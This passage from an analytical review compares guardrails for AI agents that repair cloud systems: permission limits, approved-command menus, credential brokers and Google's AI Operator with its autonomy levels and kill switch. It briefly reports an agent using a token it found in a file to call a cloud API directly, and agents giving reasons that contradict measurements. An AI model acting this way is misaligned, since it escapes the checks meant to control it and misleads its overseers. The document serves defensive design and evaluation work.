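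A company could make emergency access narrower by preparing a separate role for each subsystem, or by letting the agent borrow permissions within a budget, as in Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege. A role for one subsystem works if the fault is in the subsystem the alert suggests. In the hotel example, an emergency role for the booking service would still have lacked permission to recreate the storage class, so someone would have had to unlock another role.

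### A fixed menu of safe actions

The opposite approach is to give the agent a short list of approved actions and refuse everything else, even in an emergency. Yang and colleagues' system, AOI, combines such a list with a strict division of powers among agents. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run any commands. The Probe can run only read-only commands. The Executor can make changes, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns, and it can check the system again before it acts.

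With GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, AOI repaired seven of AIOpsLab's thirteen problems, STRATUS repaired three, and the reference agent repaired one. Yang and colleagues conclude that restricting an agent can make it more capable, because it has to gather evidence before it changes anything. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from their restrictions on STRATUS. When it ran with GPT-4o, about a tenth of its commands would have hung if the command filter hadn't rejected them, typically because they would have opened an interactive session that the agent couldn't use.

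AOI's results don't show how much the list of 47 patterns contributed, since AOI also differs from STRATUS in its memory and in how it summarises evidence. They also don't show that anyone can write a good list before the work is known. AIOpsLab's faults were public, so the researchers could have chosen patterns that suited those faults. A company writing a list for its own systems would have only its past incidents to work from.

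When AOI ran with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, seven of the thirteen repairs failed in all five runs. Yang and colleagues blame gaps in the model's training, such as not knowing the specialised commands that restore access to a MongoDB database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made ten of the thirteen repairs without a list of approved commands. That result fits their explanation, but it would also fit if AOI's list left out commands that the repairs needed.

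A menu suits actions that are safe in nearly every state, or whose limits fit into a few fields, like the four actions in ARBITER. The work it leaves out tends to have other features:

| Work | Why a cautious author would leave it out |
|---|---|
| Deleting a stuck storage claim | It is safe only if the claim has no disk yet |
| Opening a session inside a database to repair its accounts | The session can run any database command |
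| Starting a temporary container to test the network | It changes the cluster, although its purpose is diagnosis |
| Editing any field of a deployment | The author can't review every possible edit |
| Switching a machine's power off and on | It happens outside Kubernetes |

STRATUS tried to open an interactive session in a MongoDB database, and its filter blocked the attempt. In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, about a fifth of Codex's changes were temporary containers, which it used mainly for network tests. An agent limited to read-only access during diagnosis could not run those tests.

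Adding a condition on the system's state to each menu entry can close some of the gaps. For example, letting the agent delete a storage claim is reasonable only if the claim has no disk. Other gaps will remain, because a new kind of failure may need an action that nobody has thought to add. The agent then has to hand the incident to a person, who can add the action to the menu afterwards. A menu therefore works best for failures that recur. How many of a company's incidents it covers depends on how often that company's failures repeat, which the benchmarks can't show.

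### How often do agents cause harm in production?

All these tests used simulated failures in systems without real customers. There is much less evidence from production. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classified 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability in cloud systems and related fields. Of the 1,003 studies whose abstracts made the type of test clear, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. This figure is approximate because a language model did much of the screening from titles and abstracts, using rules written by a single author. The review identifies dependable operation by AI agents as one of the main gaps in the research.

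The reports that do exist mostly come from companies describing their own systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, for example, present Google's AI Operator as a system for autonomous repairs in production. They describe nightly tests, based on how engineers handled earlier incidents, as proof that an agent is ready, but outsiders can't rerun those tests. Clark and colleagues cite a survey figure that 43% of code changes made by AI get through testing and cause problems in production, but this figure is about writing software and doesn't show how often agents make an outage worse during live repairs.

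Even an honestly reported error rate for repairs would depend heavily on what the company counts. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS's first plan failed on eleven of thirteen problems, an error rate of 85%. If the company counts only the repairs that STRATUS kept even though they raised the measured severity, the rate for the same runs is zero by design. A count of customers who lost service during an attempt would probably fall in between. The company also chooses which incidents the agent handles, and an agent given only familiar ones will have a low error rate that reveals little about how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

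## How do working systems combine the two?

Google's AI Operator and several research prototypes use both permission limits and outcome limits. In their common design, the agent can propose a change but cannot make it. A broker works out what the change would do to the system in its current state. If the result is acceptable, the broker either makes the change itself or issues a short-lived credential that covers only that change.

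### Propose, check, issue

In the notation used earlier, the broker goes ahead only if

P(identity, action, resource) = allow, and T(s, action) is in G.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) follows a firewall change through such a system. An operations agent asks to open port 443 to a range of internal addresses for a new service. An approval service checks the request against company policy and signs a certificate that records the exact change. Before the agent uses the certificate, somebody decommissions the part of the network that the certificate refers to. The broker compares the live network with the certificate, finds that the target is no longer valid, and refuses to make the change. If nothing had changed, the broker would have obtained a temporary AWS credential for that one firewall group, opened the port and recorded the result.

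Each certificate works only once. The broker stores its serial number before requesting the credential, so a second request with the same certificate fails even if the first one crashed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can still carry out one approval several times, using a fresh single-use token each time, unless the issuer counts the executions. Without that count, an approval to remove one server from a pool could remove three.

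The credential can't always be as narrow as the approval. AWS can restrict a credential to one firewall group, but may be unable to restrict it to port 443. To enforce the port limit, He and Yu's broker sends such changes through a proxy, which compares the port with the certificate. Under the general rule in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a broker may make the credential narrower than the approval but never wider. If the platform can't enforce a limit precisely, the broker must add its own check or refuse to issue the credential.

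### Why each half needs the other

A state check can't stop an agent that has another way to make the change. Suppose the broker refuses to remove a third server, but the agent's machine holds an engineer's key. The agent can then call the cloud API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did with a token it found in a file. He and Yu argue formally that an agent can't change production without a valid certificate, but their proof assumes that no agent holds a working credential of its own and that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker or through a separate emergency route for people.

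Those assumptions hold only with permission limits. On AWS, He and Yu would set company-wide rules that deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker, and would let agents only read data and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, agents' accounts could read objects but not create, update or delete protected ones, and the control plane would reject any change without the broker's certificate number. These rules stay the same whatever the agent is working on, so they're much easier to write than a list of what each task needs. Setting them up in an existing company is harder, because they must cover every way that anything can change production.

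A narrow credential can still be used harmfully. A credential for taking one server group out of service works just as well at peak load as at night. It may also remain valid after the conditions that made the action safe have changed. The shortest AWS credential that the broker can request lasts 15 minutes, and customers' load can rise a lot in that time. If the credential covers a whole pool instead of one named server, the agent could remove all twenty servers in those 15 minutes. The broker can avoid this by making the change itself, so that the agent never holds the credential.

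Both halves can also miss a side effect that nobody predicted. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent with approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a trigger, an automatic rule that also adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. The command succeeds and leaves behind a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, runs the command inside a database transaction without making it permanent, and lists the changes. Write A for the approved changes and E for the observed ones. EffectMatch accepts the result only if it has a complete record of E and

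E = A.

In the example, E contains an extra notification, so EffectMatch reverses both changes. This test is stricter than an outcome limit because it rejects every unapproved effect, including harmless ones. On 206 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed all correct executions and prevented every incorrect one that the researchers tested. An operations broker could use the same method for database records. The broker couldn't leave a traffic move uncommitted while checking it, because the move affects customers immediately. For actions like that, EffectMatch can only report the mismatch and stop later steps.

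### One request through Google's system

According to Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*, Google published its white paper on AI Operator on May 28, 2026. The following example traces one request through the system, using steps from the white paper and invented numbers. Suppose a service runs in four server groups that can each handle 1,000 requests a second. The load is 2,400 requests a second, and one group starts returning errors.

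AI Operator acts under its own identity. Malesevic and Heiser, two of the white paper's authors, write in their summary, *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, that each agent must have a strong identity with assigned roles and permissions. According to the white paper, agents get access only on demand. It doesn't describe Google issuing a new credential for each approved change, so it documents this half of the design less fully than the research prototypes do.

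After investigating, AI Operator decides to drain the faulty group, moving its traffic to the other three. Actus, the program that checks and carries out changes for Google's agents, offers it a filtered list of repair tools, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. AI Operator requests one of these tools instead of writing a command, and Actus fills in the details to produce a concrete plan.

Actus then checks the plan. One check requires the action to target an open incident. This stops an agent from draining a group when nobody has reported a problem, but it can't establish that the drain will help. Actus also does a dry run to predict the effect, and looks for other changes in progress. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that a drain must pass a capacity check and global rate limits as well. With an illustrative requirement of 20% headroom, the results would be:

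| Situation | Load (requests/s) | Capacity after the drain | Headroom | Capacity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 2,400 | 3,000 | 25% | passes |
| Evening peak | 2,800 | 3,000 | 7% | fails |
| Normal load, another agent is draining a second group | 2,400 | 2,000 | none | fails |

The third row shows why Actus has to check for concurrent changes. If it counted the second group as healthy because that group's drain hadn't finished, it would calculate 25% headroom and approve a change that would cause an overload.

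Google also estimates the risk of each action from its context, including software releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget (the amount of failure that the service's targets still allow). If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus holds the request and asks an engineer to approve it. According to the paper, a failed safety check can also lead to human approval, so engineers can waive at least some of these outcome limits. As a stricter limit, Google wants its infrastructure tools to be unable to take down production on their own, whoever calls them.

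Production usually looks abnormal during an incident. If Actus is sensitive to this, it will send many repairs to engineers for approval when they are busiest, and if it isn't, it may let risky repairs through. The paper doesn't report how often repairs need approval.

Once the drain starts, Actus polls the infrastructure to check whether it succeeded, while AI Operator watches the alert. A drain can succeed without clearing the alert, for instance if the errors come from a database that all four groups share. AI Operator then looks for another repair. The paper mentions undoing harmful repairs only as an ability of fully autonomous agents, so the drained group's traffic might stay on the other three groups. If AI Operator then tried to drain a second group, the capacity check should block the drain because only three groups would be serving.

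Engineers can use the Red Button at any point to pause agents' changes, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' authority to act without approval. Pausing has risks, since it could stop a drain when only half the traffic has moved.

### Autonomy levels

Whether a person has to approve the drain depends on AI Operator's autonomy level for that kind of incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels:

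| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the change | Handles unfamiliar, multi-step repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | person | person | person | person |
| L1, assisted | AI | person | person | person |
| L2, partial autonomy | AI | person | AI | person |
| L3, high autonomy | AI | AI | AI | person |
| L4, full autonomy | AI | AI | AI | AI |

AI Operator currently needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2) but can handle minor incidents without it (L3). When an L3 request is risky, Actus sends it to an engineer for approval, which in effect lowers it to L2. Actus runs its safety checks at both levels, so outcome limits still apply when an agent no longer needs human approval.

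To move up a level for a particular kind of incident, an agent has to do well on past incidents of that kind for which engineers have verified the right repair. Google counts an answer as correct only if every detail matches, such as the exact program and version to roll back. These tests measure how often the agent chooses the same repair as the engineers, but not whether Actus would stop it when it chooses a bad one.

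The paper says that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but it gives no rate of harmful actions that Actus blocked or missed, and no count of safe repairs that Actus held up. Its figures for faster repairs measure the effect of diagnostic tools, not the guardrails. A tool that suggests a likely cause shortened the average time to contain an incident by 10%, and dashboards that collect the relevant evidence shortened it by about 44% for the incidents they support.

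### OpenKedge and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary

He and Yu have published more detail about their own designs, which are parts of one proposed system. In *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent submits the change it wants instead of calling the cloud API. OpenKedge looks up which resources depend on the target and how much traffic is arriving, then evaluates the request against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. If the rules allow the change, OpenKedge writes a contract

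C = (action, resource, period)

and gives the agent a temporary AWS credential with exactly that scope. The state check happens before the agent receives the credential, so this version is exposed to changes in load while the credential lasts.

He and Yu tested OpenKedge on two simulated outages. In one, an agent tried to delete a server that it believed nobody was using, although other programs depended on it. In the other, an agent tried to shrink a cluster during peak traffic. Both requests were correctly formed, so a permission limit could have let them through, but OpenKedge blocked both. He and Yu don't report how many times they ran the scenarios. Somebody had also already written rules about dependencies and traffic, and He and Yu acknowledge that hand-written policies require human foresight. They leave learning new rules from past events to future work.

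Their Sovereign Assurance Boundary adds a way to handle slow approvals. If an engineer needs twenty minutes to review a request, the system may have changed before the approved action runs. The certificate therefore records the policy version that applied and a digest of the evidence behind the approval. The broker compares the live state with that evidence, as described earlier, and also rejects the certificate if the policy has since changed or somebody has revoked approvals of that kind.

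How much review a proposal needs depends on a score:

risk = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU,

where B is the number of things affected, P is any increase in privileges, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the change is to reverse, and U is the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights. In He and Yu's example, a firewall change scores 8.5, which means that automated reviewers and people must both sign it. Restarting a program that stores no data needs only a policy check, and agents may never delete audit logs. Adding the five terms can understate some dangers. Deleting one small volume affects few things and needs no new privileges, so it could score lower than a large change that is easy to reverse.

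The prototype ran on one workstation with simulated cloud services. Three engineers labeled 500 proposals with the correct decision, and He and Yu ran the system on the full set five times. It admitted unsafe proposals at a rate of 0.4%. If that is a share of all 2,500 attempts, it means ten cases, perhaps the same two proposals in every run. The system chose the same type of review as the engineers 96.8% of the time, and sent 68.2% fewer proposals to people than a process in which people approve everything. He and Yu don't report how many safe proposals it refused. Their four case studies, including a firewall change during an outage, describe how the system should behave.

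The execution broker is the only one of these prototypes whose final check He and Yu report testing against live cloud services. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, mostly to look up the live state and obtain credentials. This delay hardly matters in a repair that takes minutes. He and Yu also gave the broker 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, such as reused certificates and forbidden ports, and it rejected all of them. The broker explicitly checks for each of those faults, so this result shows that the checks work but not that they cover every possible fault.

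When set to tolerate no changes since approval, the broker wrongly refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated busy system. Even edits to descriptions and tags could trigger a refusal, though they would rarely make an action unsafe. If the broker goes more than five seconds without reaching the service that records revocations, it refuses every request. This protects against outdated approvals, but a network failure could disable the agents that would otherwise repair it, and a person would then have to use the emergency route.

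| System | What its authors have shown | What remains a proposal or an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Actus | Google reports using the wider system on thousands of incidents, without safety figures | Full autonomy for unfamiliar incidents |
| OpenKedge | Refusals in two simulated outages | Learning safety rules from past events |
| Sovereign Assurance Boundary | 2,500 approval decisions with simulated services | The four case studies |
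| Sovereign Execution Broker | Delays on live AWS and Kubernetes, and rejection of nine injected faults | That no agent keeps another credential |

### The missing comparison

A targeted search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that ran the same operations tasks under permission limits alone, outcome limits alone, and both. The closest is He and Yu's test of the execution broker. They made the same changes with ordinary permissions, with a checker that applies fixed policies, and with the full broker, but compared only the delay. For Kubernetes, the estimated median times were 12.5, 21.0 and 40.7 milliseconds, respectively. They injected faults only into the full broker, so the results don't show how many harmful changes the two simpler arrangements would have let through.

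*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) comes closer to measuring what each check adds. He and Yu sent 2,500 unsafe requests and 7,500 harmless ones to a version of OpenKedge with two checks in sequence. Policy rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests. The other 175 satisfied the rules, but the second check found that the agent's stated reason contradicted the system's measurements. For example, an agent might give an overloaded processor as its reason for shutting down a machine when the actual load was 15%. The system carried out all 7,500 harmless requests.

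These numbers don't show the separate effects of permission limits and outcome limits, because the policy rules included both kinds, such as regional restrictions and caps on how much an action may affect. The second check ran only on requests the rules had let through, so it might also have caught many of the other 2,325. It tests the agent's reason for an action rather than the action's result, so an agent that correctly reports an overloaded machine would pass even if shutting the machine down would cause an outage. The perfect scores on both harmful and harmless requests suggest that the simulated cases were easier to tell apart than real ones would be.

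Research on attacks has the same gap. *ToolFence* (2026) removes the parts of an authorization system one at a time and finds that checking the tool and the type of effect doesn't stop an attacker from choosing harmful arguments. All those parts are permission limits, and the benchmark contains attacks rather than outages. Sankar and colleagues compared LEANGUARD's state-based rules with Progent's permission limit on the same tasks, but those were customer-service tasks, and no agent worked under both systems at once.

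Separate tests of each limit can't replace the missing experiment, because a repair has to pass both. Suppose a permission limit wrongly blocks 10% of the steps that repairs need, and a state check wrongly blocks 5%. If these errors are independent, the chance that a five-step repair meets no false denial is

permission limit alone: 0.90⁵ ≈ 59%

outcome limit alone: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

both: (0.90 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 46%.

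The errors of the two limits may well be correlated. If both rely on the same outdated inventory of production servers, they will tend to miss the same harms, and together they will protect the service less than their separate results suggest.
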